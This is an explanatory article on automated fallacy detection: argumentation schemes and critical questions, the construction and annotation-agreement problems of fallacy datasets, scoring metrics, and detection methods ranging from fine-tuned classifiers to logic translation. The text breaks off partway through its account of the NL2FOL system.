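# Automated fallacy detection and the evaluation of machine-written critiques

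## Arguments, fallacies and critiques: the basic concepts

Automated fallacy detection is the use of software to find recognised errors of reasoning in text. Given an argument, a detector might label it a slippery slope or report that it contains no fallacy. The work draws on argumentation theory, which studies how people reason with one another in ordinary language, and on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text. The most closely related task is the automatic writing of critiques. A critique is a text that gives reasons why all or part of a position fails or is weaker than it looks, where the position is the statement or argument the critique addresses. Both tasks involve finding what is wrong with an argument, but a system that detects fallacies well may not write good critiques. Whether it can even help to judge critiques depends on distinctions that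 people often blur when they talk about fallacies in everyday language.

People increasingly ask language models to criticise arguments that nobody can check against an answer key. Someone can check a reported bug by running the program, but no list of the true weaknesses exists for a policy proposal or a philosophical essay, and a fluent objection may be worthless. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) describes a similar problem with misinformation, where language models often lack up-to-date knowledge and invent facts, and people do not always agree on what is true. It proposes that models raise questions about an argument, which a person could then use to expose its faults. Fallacy labels are another possible approach. They would give evaluators something fixed to score if every argument either clearly matched a known type of error or clearly didn't.

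### Arguments and fallacies

An argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, give reasons to accept another, the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Most everyday arguments are weaker. Philosophers call them defeasible because new information can remove the support that the premises give the conclusion. For example, "The bakery's lights are on, so it is open" is a decent argument until someone mentions that the cleaners come in at six.

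The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry starts from a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should include how an argument seems, and about much else that makes an argument fallacious. Automated detection requires a fixed list of labels, so in that context a fallacy is a recognised type of faulty reasoning that can pass for good reasoning.

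A formal fallacy is an error in an argument's logical form, so it is still visible when letters replace the content. One example is denying the antecedent: "If the council is bankrupt, it will close the library. It is not bankrupt. So it will not close the library." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the council could still close the library for another reason, such as a leaking roof. The pattern "if P then Q; not P; so not Q" is invalid whatever P and Q stand for.

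Most of the fallacies that automated detectors look for are informal. To see what is wrong with an informal fallacy, a reader has to know what the words mean and something about the world. In the encyclopedia entry's example, someone claims that unemployment fell in the fourth quarter because the government had abolished the petrol tax in the second. The timing fits, but new machinery or foreign demand could equally explain the fall. Textbooks call this *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". An informal fallacy can also be deductively valid. Someone who begs the question puts the conclusion among the premises, so the conclusion follows, but the argument gives no independent reason to believe it.

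### Schemes and critical questions

Bad informal arguments look much like good ones. "My cardiologist says I should take this drug" and "my favourite singer says I should take this drug" have nearly the same form, and logic textbooks used to class all such arguments as the fallacy of appeal to authority. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this rejected too many arguments, since people have to rely on experts. He worked instead with argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday inference, and attached to each scheme a set of critical questions, the checks that an argument of that pattern must pass. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, puts the number of schemes at about 60, while *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills* (2023), a survey of research on feedback to people who write arguments, puts it at roughly 80.

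The scheme for argument from expert opinion, as Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets it out, runs:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject domain S that contains proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Six critical questions go with it:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source?
- Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
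- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?
- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

These six questions are a selection for teaching. Walton lists sub-questions under them, such as whether the expert is biased. The templates that Calvo Figueras and Agerri drew up from his work include further checks, such as whether the arguer quotes the expert directly.

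Once someone asks a critical question, the premises are no longer enough to support the conclusion until the arguer gives an adequate answer. Each good answer makes the argument stronger, though never conclusive. For example, an argument from expert opinion is bad if the answer to "Is the source an expert in the subject?" is plainly no, and merely weak if nobody can answer clearly.

According to Walton, whether a critic can defeat an argument just by asking a question depends on the question. Carneades, a computer model of argumentation that he helped to develop, treats some critical questions as assumptions, which the arguer must defend when challenged, and others as exceptions, which the challenger must back with evidence. A critique that questions someone's motives without offering evidence may therefore fail to weaken the argument.

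Walton also adopts the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating an argument. An undercutter breaks the link between the premises and the conclusion, while a rebuttal gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose we conclude that Pluto is not a planet because Bob, an astronomer, says so. Evidence that Bob is untrustworthy undercuts this argument, but Pluto may still not be a planet. Critical questions mostly undercut arguments, and it is easy to mistake a successful undercutter for a refutation.

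Schemes matter to fallacy detection because many fallacies are arguments that follow a scheme but fail one of its critical questions. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, illustrate this with two arguments about climate. One cites a named climatologist and is a good appeal to expert opinion. The other makes the same case but cites a talk-show host, so it fails the critical question about expertise. In a test set, the climatologist version is the fallacious argument's scheme-matched negative, meaning a good argument that uses the same scheme and answers the critical question that the fallacy fails.

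### A position to take apart

Here is an invented position, of the sort that might turn up in a letter to a local paper:

> Our council should move its staff to a four-day week. The actor Lena Hart says it made her film company more productive. In Norham, sick days fell by a fifth in the year after the council there made the change.

The opening sentence is the conclusion, and the other two support it.

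The sentence about Hart is most obviously read as an argument from expert opinion that leaves the field question unanswered. Nothing suggests that acting makes a person an expert on how to organise office work. An earlier version of Walton's list, from 1989, fits the case even better because it included the question of whether the source is really an expert or someone cited for popularity or celebrity.

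A more charitable reading is that Hart's sentence is an argument from position to know, a scheme in which a source is credible because she is placed to know the facts, even without professional expertise. Hart is talking about her own company and has presumably seen what happened there. The templates in Calvo Figueras and Agerri for this scheme cover whether she is in a position to know, whether she is honest, and whether she said it. She probably does well on these. The weak point is then the step from a film company to a council, which is an argument from example, and it is unclear whether her company is a typical case. The wording of the letter doesn't settle which reading is right, so a critic who picks the less charitable one is making a judgement that the text doesn't require.

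The Norham sentence uses the scheme that Walton named argument from correlation to cause, which infers that A causes B because the two are correlated. Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, lists other explanations for such a correlation: B might cause A, something else might cause both, or the two might coincide by chance. The order of events makes it unlikely that the drop in sick days caused the new working week, but the other explanations remain possible. Norham may have had a mild flu season, or tightened its rules on absence as part of the same reorganisation, and evidence from one council over one year does little to rule out chance. Walton did not consider such arguments inherently fallacious. He thought they were often presumptively correct, but also often weak because people overlook other factors.

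Even if the causal finding about Norham were solid, applying it to "our council" would require an argument from analogy, whose critical questions concern whether the two councils are alike in relevant ways. The position as a whole is practical reasoning, which moves from a goal, and an action that would serve it, to the claim that someone ought to take that action. The critical questions for this scheme concern conflicting goals (such as keeping the counter open on Fridays), alternative actions and their cost, and side effects. The letter never states its goal. Hart's testimony is about output and the Norham figure is about absence, and a four-day week might improve one without the other.

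### Detection, classification and critique

Three different tasks can start from the same letter. Detection is deciding whether an argument is fallacious. Classification is choosing the type of fallacy from a list, such as "appeal to authority" for the Hart sentence. Benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare systems, often combine the two by offering several fallacy types plus one non-fallacious class. In many benchmarks this class is labelled "valid", but the label does not refer to deductive validity. Singh and colleagues point out that the class includes whatever the makers of the dataset did not label as a fallacy, even remarks that are not arguments.

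A fallacy charge is the claim that a particular argument commits a particular fallacy. A critique has to do more, as the Norham sentence shows. The likely charge there is *post hoc*. If Norham's staff went from five days a week to four, and the council counts sick days as working days missed, then staff have a fifth fewer working days on which to be off sick. Sick days will drop by about a fifth if staff fall ill as often as before. The figure in the letter would then be what one would expect if the change did nothing for anyone's health.

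No fallacy label captures that objection. The *post hoc* charge is slightly misleading, because on this account the four-day week did cause the drop, though not in a way that supports the letter-writer's argument. A critic finds the problem by thinking about what the number measures. To repair the argument, a constructive critic would suggest comparing sick days per hundred days worked, before and after the change, in Norham and in similar councils that kept the five-day week.

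The survey of feedback research makes a similar distinction, treating the identification of schemes and fallacies as important but of limited use as effective feedback to a writer. The difference in output also affects scoring. Evaluators can compare a yes-or-no answer or a label with the one human annotators gave, but to score a paragraph of criticism they need either a list of known flaws or a rubric, a set of written standards for a rater to apply.

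### How researchers score detectors

Suppose a test set holds 100 arguments, 40 of them fallacious according to its annotators, and a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged as fallacious | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Non-fallacious | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Precision is the share of flagged arguments that are fallacious. If a detector flags 36 arguments and 30 of them are fallacious, its precision is 30/36, or 83%. Recall is the share of all fallacious arguments that the detector flags. If there are 40 in total, its recall is 30/40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 2 × 0.83 × 0.75 ÷ (0.83 + 0.75), or about 0.79. For classification, researchers often compute F1 for each fallacy type and average the scores. This average, called macro-F1, gives rare types the same weight as common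 ones.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-fallacious arguments that the detector flags, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fallacies are. If the same detector checks 1,000 arguments of which only 40 are fallacious, it still catches 30, but it also flags 96 of the 960 good ones. Precision falls from 83% to 24%, so about three out of every four flagged arguments are not fallacious.

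All these figures treat the annotators' labels as the truth. Researchers measure how far annotators agree with one another using chance-corrected agreement, most often a statistic called kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each call half of 100 arguments fallacious and agree on 80, the agreement expected by chance is 50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each annotator instead calls only ten arguments fallacious, with no overlap between the two sets, they still agree on 80, all of which both judged not fallacious. The agreement expected by chance is then 82, so kappa drops to −0.11.

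In a study by Singh and colleagues, two annotators sorted 183 benchmark items into three categories. They agreed on 86.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.74, which most researchers would call good. But only half of their labels matched on the scheme-matched good arguments, the rare category that the study was about.

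## How fallacy datasets are built and labelled

Researchers have obtained fallacy labels in two main ways. Some pick a type of fallacy and have a person or a language model write a text that contains it. Others collect text that people wrote for other purposes, such as Reddit comments or debate speeches, and ask readers which fallacies it contains. The first method gives researchers as many examples of each type as they want, though the examples may be cruder than the mistakes people usually make. Collected text is more realistic, but readers often disagree about which fallacies it contains, or whether it contains any.

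### Fallacies written to order

In 2017, Ivan Habernal and colleagues released Argotario, a game whose players write fallacious answers to questions. In *MAFALDA*, a benchmark that merges several earlier datasets, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) count five types of fallacy in Argotario, including ad hominem (attacking the person instead of the argument) and hasty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases). Argotario also has a non-fallacious class.

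For CoCoLoFa (2024), Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to comment on news articles, with a language model to help them draft. Workers had to either commit one of eight fallacies or avoid committing any. The label therefore records what the writer intended, which isn't always what they produced. Singh and colleagues report that experts judged 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid", meaning that the writer tried to commit a fallacy but produced a good argument of the same scheme. Yeh and colleagues considered checking comments against critical questions, but decided there were too few errors to justify it. An error rate of 5% is low for this field, but each of these errors trains a detector to flag a good argument for resembling a fallacy, and the non-fallacious class has very few examples of such arguments to counteract this.

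Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write the fallacies for *Reason from Fallacy*. They had it turn each of 67 short statements into 12 different fallacies, then proofread the resulting 804 sentences by hand. GPT-4 turned "Peter visited China last year" into an argument that Peter is European and so all Europeans have been to China. Nobody is likely to argue this in earnest, so a detector that catches it may still miss a hasty generalisation in a newspaper column. Li and colleagues had planned to include a thirteenth type, equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. They dropped it because GPT-4 could hardly ever write one correctly, a failure they attributed partly to a vague definition in an earlier dataset, LOGIC.

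LOGIC, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2022, takes its examples from online quizzes. Quiz writers want students to find the right answer, so the fallacies are short and fairly clear, such as "We know God exists because he made everything" for circular reasoning. A companion set, LOGICCLIMATE, uses the same 13 fallacy types but has longer passages from climate news, which Jin and colleagues found through the Climate Feedback website. Neither set has a non-fallacious class, so researchers can use them to test whether a system names fallacies correctly but not to calculate its false-positive rate.

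### Fallacies found in real text

In 2021 Saumya Sahai and colleagues published a dataset of Reddit discussions that covers eight types of fallacy. Their annotators looked for one type at a time, answering a question like "Is this a slippery slope?" rather than "What is wrong with this comment?" Even so, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.52 overall and from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the type.

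Asking about one type at a time can also leave fallacious texts in the non-fallacious class. A comment that passes the check for slippery slopes may still contain a false dilemma (offering two options when there are others) that nobody looked for. Helwe and colleagues re-annotated a sample of texts from earlier datasets and found that some of the 71 labelled non-fallacious contained a fallacy of another type. More than 90% of the 8,576 texts they imported from the Reddit dataset carried the non-fallacious label, so even a small error rate would affect many texts. If a detector correctly finds a fallacy in one of these mislabelled texts, its answer will be counted as a false positive.

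Pierpaolo Goffredo and colleagues' 2022 dataset sorts fallacies from US presidential debates into six broad types: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope and slogan. Some have subtypes, such as flag-waving under appeal to emotion. On a subset of the fallacies, agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The dataset has no non-fallacious class, so the task is to name a fallacy that is known to be there.

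The 2023 version made the task harder by requiring systems to find the fallacies as well. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tasks for testing language models, includes this version. The model has to divide a text into spans (continuous stretches of text) and label each one as one of the six types or "no fallacy". It gets credit only if its span matches the annotators' span exactly.

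Few people could pass an exact-matching test against each other. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for which two annotators later applied the same guidelines to new debates. Their marked passages overlapped 236 times, but the boundaries were identical in only 110 of those cases. Exact matching would therefore have counted the annotators as disagreeing in more than half of the cases where both had seen a fallacy in the same place.

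### Different lists of fallacies

A system trained on one dataset may do badly on another because the two use different lists of fallacies. Mancini and colleagues give "We won the Cold War because we invested and we went forward" as an example of false cause, while Helwe and colleagues use it to illustrate causal oversimplification, the fallacy of picking out one cause among many. The debate dataset doesn't include causal oversimplification, so its annotators couldn't have chosen it.

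To build a common list, Helwe and colleagues compared the types in earlier datasets and merged those that were the same or nearly the same, such as begging the question and circular reasoning. They split appeal to emotion, which they thought too broad, into appeals to fear, anger, pity and positive emotion. They also removed most types that only one dataset used. The remaining 23 types cover most earlier work but are few enough for an annotator to keep in mind, whereas Wikipedia lists 149. The types are grouped into fallacies of logic, emotion and credibility, and a level above these groups records only whether a text is fallacious.

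Each fallacy type has a template with blanks. For hasty generalisation, the annotator has to fill in the sample, the much larger population it came from, and the conclusion drawn from the sample. This takes longer than choosing a label, but the annotator has to show where the faulty step is, and others can check the record.

Helwe and colleagues count only arguments as fallacies, so this list omits some types in the other datasets. The debate dataset labels "We have to practice what we preach" as a slogan, but on their view it isn't a fallacy because it gives no reason for a conclusion. Likewise, an insult is an ad hominem fallacy only when someone uses it as a reason to reject what a person has said.

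Their definition of a fallacy, an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, is harder to defend. Taken literally, it makes nearly every defeasible argument a fallacy, including the one about the lights in the bakery. The annotators don't seem to have taken it literally, since their guidelines accept the argument that you should wear a mask on public transport during a pandemic because otherwise you could get infected. That argument is reasonable, but its premise doesn't guarantee its conclusion. However, the prompt for the language models included the strict definition, so a model that followed it literally would have flagged arguments that the annotators accepted.

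Many of the labels changed when Helwe and colleagues re-annotated 200 texts with the new list and new annotators. Of these texts, 124 came from the Reddit dataset, 59 from LOGIC and LOGICCLIMATE, and 17 from the debates. In 71.5% of the texts, the new labels included at least one of the original fallacies, or both sets of annotators found none. Helwe and colleagues attributed the remaining differences mainly to their changes to the list. They judged 63 of the 200 texts to be free of fallacies.

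### Why annotators disagree

Annotators disagree partly because one argument can fit several fallacy types. Helwe and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a candidate to win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. If the earlier win has nothing to do with the next, this is false causality. But a previous winner may well have an advantage, for example because more voters have heard of him. In that case, the mistake is ignoring everything else that affects an election, which would be causal oversimplification. Two annotators can therefore choose different labels without misunderstanding the sentence or misapplying a definition.

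Readers also fill in different unstated premises. "Are you for America? Vote for me!" is a false dilemma if the speaker is implying that everyone else is against America, but not every reader will infer that. Taste also partly determines how insulting a remark must be to count as ad hominem, or how frightening it must be to count as an appeal to fear.

Annotators sometimes disagree about a label because they disagree about the facts. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!", which may look like sensible advice to one annotator and like scaremongering to another who knows that Covid-19 doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces. The annotators could settle this by looking up the facts, but in the New Hampshire example, more information about the election might not settle which label is better.

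Annotators tend to agree more when the question is simpler. In an earlier study, Habernal and colleagues got a kappa of 0.79 when they asked people only whether a comment was ad hominem, but agreement fell when they asked which kind of ad hominem it was. In 2019, Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. Their initial agreement was only 0.26, on a statistic that accounts for where the marked passages begin and end, and it rose to 0.60 after the annotators discussed their differences. The higher figure mostly shows that those annotators could reach an agreement, and another group might have settled on different labels after just as much discussion.

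### Scoring against several correct labels

Most of these datasets give each example one official label, which annotators choose by vote or discussion. If the official label for the New Hampshire argument is causal oversimplification, a system that answers "false causality" is marked wrong, even though that is also a good answer. Helwe and colleagues dealt with this by letting a span have several correct labels. Five of them, all computer scientists, discussed every fallacy and recorded alternatives where they couldn't agree on a single type or thought more than one was right. They marked 203 spans, 65 of which have at least two acceptable labels. When "no fallacy" is one of the alternatives, a system may either flag the span or leave it alone.

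Their metric compares each span the system marks with each span the annotators marked. If the system's label is not among the accepted ones, the comparison scores 0. Otherwise the score is the length of the overlap divided by the length of one of the two spans:

- For precision, divide by the length of the system's span. Take the best score for each span the system marked, then average over all of them.
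- For recall, divide by the length of the annotators' span. Take the best score for each span the annotators marked, leaving out the optional ones, then average over the rest.

The letter about the four-day week has three sentences, which this example treats as equally long. The annotators might label sentences 1 and 2, the proposal and Lena Hart's endorsement, as either appeal to authority or hasty generalisation, and sentence 3, about Norham, as either false causality or no fallacy. A system labels sentence 2 as an appeal to authority and sentences 2 and 3 together as a hasty generalisation.

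The system's first span lies entirely within sentences 1 and 2 and has an accepted label, so it scores 1. Only half of its second span lies there, so that span scores 0.5. Precision is the average of the two, 0.75. Sentence 3 doesn't count towards recall because flagging it was optional. Each of the system's spans covers half of sentences 1 and 2, so the best score, and therefore recall, is 0.5. F1 is 0.6. If the annotators had been required to choose one label for Hart's endorsement and had picked hasty generalisation, the system's first answer would have scored 0. The same output would then have had a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of about 0.33.

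By convention, precision is 1 when a system marks nothing, since it has produced no false positives, and recall is 1 when the text contains no fallacies. A system that marks nothing in a text without fallacies therefore scores 1 on both.

Using only the best match also fixes a fault in the metric that Helwe and colleagues adapted from Da San Martino's group. That metric added up all the matches, so recall could exceed 1. Suppose a system reads "You are a liar. Therefore you are wrong." and marks the first sentence as ad hominem and the whole text as tu quoque, the fallacy of dismissing a claim because the speaker doesn't live up to it. Both fallacies belong to the credibility group. If an evaluator scores only the groups and adds up the matches, the first sentence contributes 0.25 and the whole text 1, giving a recall of 1.25 instead of the 1 given by the best match.

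A drawback of the scheme is that all accepted labels count equally. A system earns the same score for a label that one annotator insisted on as for the one that the other four preferred, so its score doesn't show which it chose.

Helwe and colleagues also asked four volunteers to annotate 20 of the texts, which took some of them up to four hours. The volunteers averaged an F1 of 0.75 for whether there was a fallacy but only 0.19 for its exact type. When one volunteer's labels were used as the answer key for the others, the best result for exact type was 0.14. Helwe and colleagues take this as evidence that their own labels are better than any volunteer's. They may be right, but an answer key with several correct answers is also easier to match, and 20 texts is a small sample. The low scores are more informative than the small gap between them. For one sentence about gun regulations, each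 volunteer gave a different answer, while the official label was that it contained no fallacy. Helwe and colleagues attribute such confusions to over-complicated sentences, so some of the disagreement probably comes from misreading.

### Keeping each annotator's labels

FAINA, a dataset published by Alan Ramponi and colleagues in 2025, keeps each annotator's labels separate. It contains Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health, spanning four years. Two experts with different backgrounds labelled passages, which can overlap, with 20 types of fallacy. Over five rounds of annotation and discussion, they corrected mistakes but kept the disagreements that remained. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition based on the dataset, in which teams predict either which fallacies a post contains or exactly where they are. The competition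 treats both experts' labels as equally valid.

MAFALDA pools alternative labels, so a system can match one annotator on one sentence and another on the next and still get full marks, even if no single reader would have held both views. Separate labels let a researcher check whether the system's answers match one expert's reading of the whole post. They also show how often the two experts disagreed, which a single official label does not show. Two experts may not cover all the reasonable ways to read a post.

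### Two recent competitions

MM-ArgFallacy2025 used the presidential debates again and added the audio, so that teams could use tone of voice as well as words. The training data contained 1,228 fallacies from earlier debates. For the test set, Mancini and colleagues had two annotators label 2,154 sentences from Trump's 2024 debates with Biden and Harris. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on whether a sentence was fallacious and 0.50 on the type of fallacy. It was highest for slogans, at 0.71, and lowest for false cause, at 0.22.

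These differences affect the results because some types are much more common than others. Of the 229 fallacies in the test set, 142 are appeals to emotion, 46 are ad hominem, 16 are appeals to authority, 16 are false causes and 9 are slogans. There are no slippery slopes. The organisers rank classification systems by macro-F1, so the 16 false causes, on which the annotators barely agreed, count for as much as the 142 appeals to emotion. The 1,946 non-fallacious sentences are the rest of what the candidates said.

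Touché, a series of competitions on argumentation, chose its non-fallacious arguments more carefully. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) explains that the organisers picked entries from the Reddit dataset that are not fallacious but whose reasoning resembles a particular fallacy. For example, a legitimate appeal to an authority can appear alongside fallacious ones. The dataset also records which fallacy each of these entries could be confused with. These entries are much closer to the scheme-matched negatives that other datasets lack. However, the organisers did not write each good argument as the counterpart of a specific bad one, so good and bad arguments can also differ in topic and length. Some of the non-fallacious entries may also contain a different fallacy from the one they resemble, if Touché kept the original verdicts from annotators who were checking for only one type.

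Teams could enter any of three tasks: deciding whether an argument is fallacious, naming one of eight fallacies, or classifying the scheme of a good argument. For the third task, teams decided only whether the argument was about what to do or what to believe, and whether it relied on the subject itself or on a source such as an expert. These two distinctions replaced Walton's long list of schemes.

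Reddit comments often make little sense without their thread, so the organisers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrite them. Touché (2026) describes two versions in its guidance for participants. The "base" version adds the missing context, and the "enhanced" version also makes the scheme and any fallacy clearer.

The enhanced version of a comment can change its argument. In Touché's example, a commenter says that a friend's Honda died early and that their own had repeated transmission trouble, and concludes that the brand is unreliable and overrated. In the enhanced version, the commenter concludes that every Honda ever made is unreliable and that no one should buy one. Both are hasty generalisations, but the second is far worse and much easier to spot. Touché separately evaluates systems that use the enhanced versions, which is sensible because their scores are weak evidence of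 how well a system would handle the comments that people wrote.

| Dataset | Text | Who labelled it, and agreement | Fallacy types | Non-fallacious class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | Answers written in a game | Players | 5 | Yes |
| Sahai and colleagues (2021) | Reddit discussions | Annotators checking one type at a time; kappa 0.52 | 8 | Yes, but only for the type they checked |
| LOGIC and LOGICCLIMATE (2022) | Quiz examples and climate news | Annotators, who reconciled their differences | 13 | No |
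| Goffredo and colleagues (2022, 2023) | US presidential debates | Annotators; alpha 0.46–0.60 in 2022 | 6 | None in 2022; unmarked text in 2023 |
| CoCoLoFa (2024) | Comments on news articles, written for the dataset | Crowd workers, through the type they were asked to write | 8 | Yes |
| MAFALDA (2023) | 200 texts from three of the sources above | Five researchers, who kept alternative labels | 23 | Yes, 63 texts |
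| FAINA (2025) | Italian social media posts | Two experts, whose labels stay separate | 20 | Unmarked text |
| MM-ArgFallacy2025 test set | 2024 US presidential debates | Two annotators; kappa 0.48 for detection, 0.50 for type | 6, of which 5 occur | Yes, 1,946 sentences |
| Touché (2026) | Reddit comments rewritten by a language model | Based on Sahai and colleagues' dataset | 8 | Yes, chosen to resemble fallacies |

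## How detection systems work

The simplest fallacy detector is a text classifier that learns from labelled examples, much as a spam filter does. It can often label an argument correctly from the wording alone, without identifying the premises and conclusion. Later designs are meant to make the system analyse the reasoning, for example by showing it similar arguments, translating the text into logic or asking questions about it. Some also produce output a person can check, such as a counterexample.

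### Fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that has already learned general patterns of English and training it further on a particular task. Around 2022, researchers usually chose BERT, RoBERTa or ELECTRA, which are small models built to analyze text rather than generate it. The model splits an argument into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding (a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words) for each one. A final layer turns the embeddings into one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for ad hominem, false cause and slippery slope become 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the software adjusts the model so that the annotators' label becomes more probable.

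The output is a label and a probability, with no reason. In *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (2023), Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues trained all three models on the quiz examples in LOGIC. They measured weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each fallacy type but gives common types more weight. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.60 on new quiz examples, but only between 0.12 and 0.22 on the climate news in LOGICCLIMATE, where guessing types by their frequency in the training data scored 0.08. News is harder than quiz questions, but a drop this large suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to quizzes.

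Classifiers with a non-fallacious class can also miss fallacies entirely. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, ModernBERT, on CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types plus "none". Of the fallacious comments it misclassified, it labeled 77% as "none" and the rest as the wrong fallacy.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues, who made LOGIC, tried to stop their classifier from relying on topic words by hiding them. Their program replaces content words with numbered placeholders and reuses a number when the same content comes up again. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, reproduce an example about someone who passes their exams every time they wear a certain necklace, and concludes that wearing it causes them to pass. After masking, it reads roughly:

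> Every time [1] [2], [1] [3]. Therefore, [2] causes [1] to [3].

The classifier, which is based on ELECTRA, compares this skeleton with a standard logical form for each fallacy, taken from the website logicallyfallacious.com.

Masking also removes information that the classifier needs. "Every time I eat peanuts, I get a rash. Therefore, eating peanuts causes me to get a rash" has the same structure as the necklace argument, but someone who noticed this pattern would have good reason to see a doctor. A reader has to know something about peanuts and necklaces to tell the two arguments apart. Papadopulos and colleagues also object that a single logical form per fallacy can't cover all the ways people commit it.

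### Similar cases and logical trees

Sourati and colleagues kept the content words and gave the classifier a similar argument to compare with the new one. Their system works in three steps:

1. A retriever computes an embedding for the new argument and for each argument in a library of past cases, then picks the cases whose embeddings are most similar.
2. An adapter reads the new argument alongside the retrieved cases and gives more weight to the parts of the combined text that seem relevant.
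3. A classifier uses the result to choose a fallacy type.

Arguments can be similar just because they share a topic. Given "There was a thunderstorm with rain therefore I did not finish my homework", a retriever might find another argument about homework that makes a different mistake. Sourati and colleagues therefore had language models write extra text for each argument, such as its goal, a counterargument or an outline of its structure. The counterargument to the thunderstorm excuse was that the student might have been tired or distracted.

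For ELECTRA, retrieval raised weighted F1 on LOGIC from 0.60 to 0.64, and adding counterarguments raised it to 0.66. On LOGICCLIMATE, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.24 and then to 0.27. These are the best results from many combinations of settings, so they may overstate the gains. The best setting retrieved only one case, from a library cut to a tenth of its full size. Sourati and colleagues found that the library's size made almost no difference, although a larger library should have helped if the system worked by finding close precedents.

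Lei and Huang (2024), in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*, observe that fallacies often contain a word like "therefore" or "likewise" that signals a connection the content doesn't support. Their program has a list of such connectives for ten relations, including cause, contrast, analogy and time. It analyses the grammar of a text, finds the connectives, and builds a tree in which each connective joins two pieces of text. In "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", "because" would join the claim about Annie to the claim about girls.

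The language model receives the tree in two forms. One is a table in the prompt that lists each connective with the text on either side. The other is an embedding, which the program computes from the bottom of the tree upwards:

> e = W<sub>r</sub>(e<sub>left</sub> ⊕ e<sub>connective</sub> ⊕ e<sub>right</sub>) + b<sub>r</sub>

Here ⊕ joins the three embeddings end to end, and the system learns the numbers W<sub>r</sub> and b<sub>r</sub> separately for each relation r. If one side contains another connective, the embedding of that smaller tree replaces e<sub>left</sub> or e<sub>right</sub>.

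This depends on people signalling their reasoning with connectives. The letter about the four-day week contains only one word from Lei and Huang's list, "after", in the sentence about Norham. The tree would record that sick days fell after the council made its change, but it would not link Norham or Lena Hart to the conclusion that "our council" should do the same.

Trees helped more with naming the type of fallacy than with detecting whether a text was fallacious. With Llama-2, a small open model from Meta, they raised macro-F1 for naming from 63.1 to 69.6 on LOGIC and from 77.2 to 84.0 on Reddit. F1 for detection rose from 83.8 to 87.2 on Argotario and from 73.6 to 76.7 on Reddit. One possible reason is that, in Lei and Huang's data, fallacious and non-fallacious texts contain the ten relations in very similar proportions, while the proportions differ between fallacy types.

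They also tested detection on a climate dataset by Tariq Alhindi and colleagues, where the best F1, 81.8, came from a system that flagged every text. Its recall and false-positive rate were therefore both 100%, and its precision and accuracy were both 69.17%, the share of fallacious texts in the test set (92 of 133). F1 doesn't count the good arguments a system correctly leaves unflagged, so a system that flags everything can get a high score when most of the test set is fallacious.

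### Translation into logic

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, use language models to translate an argument into a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A program called a solver then evaluates the formula. For example, their system, NL2FOL, can be applied to an argument from someone who met a tall man who loved cheese and now believes that all tall people like it.

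1. A language model separates the claim (a tall man loved cheese) from what is supposed to follow (all tall people like cheese).
2. It lists the things mentioned, and another model works out how they are related. The man is one of the people, so the claim is about some person, not everyone.
3. It lists the properties: being tall, loving cheese and liking cheese.
4. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the properties in pairs. Any links it finds become background knowledge. Here it decides that people who love cheese like it, and that people who like cheese love it.
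5. A language model puts the pieces together.

If Like(x) and Love(x) mean that x likes or loves cheese, the formula is:

> [∀x(Like(x) → Love(x)) ∧ ∀x(Love(x) → Like(x)) ∧ ∃x(Tall(x) ∧ Love(x))] → ∀y(Tall(y) → Like(y))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is some", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The square brackets contain the background knowledge and the claim, and the conclusion comes after them.

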